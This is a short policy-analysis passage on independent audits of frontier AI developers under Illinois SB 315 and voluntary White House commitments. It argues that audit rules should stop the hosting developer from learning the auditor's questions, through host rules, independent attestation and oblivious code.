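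Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments they made with the White House in September. A duty to hire an auditor does not by itself determine where the audit runs or who may see the questions.

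RUSI's framework, which has no legal force, recommends enclaves against theft of the weights and accidental exposure, and makes developers responsible for providing the enclaves. It lists side-channel attacks on the machines that run the model as a medium risk, but only as a way to steal the model, not to learn the auditor's questions. A rule meant to protect the auditor would therefore also have to specify who may act as host, require the auditor to verify the attestation independently, and require oblivious code wherever memory addresses could reveal information to the host.
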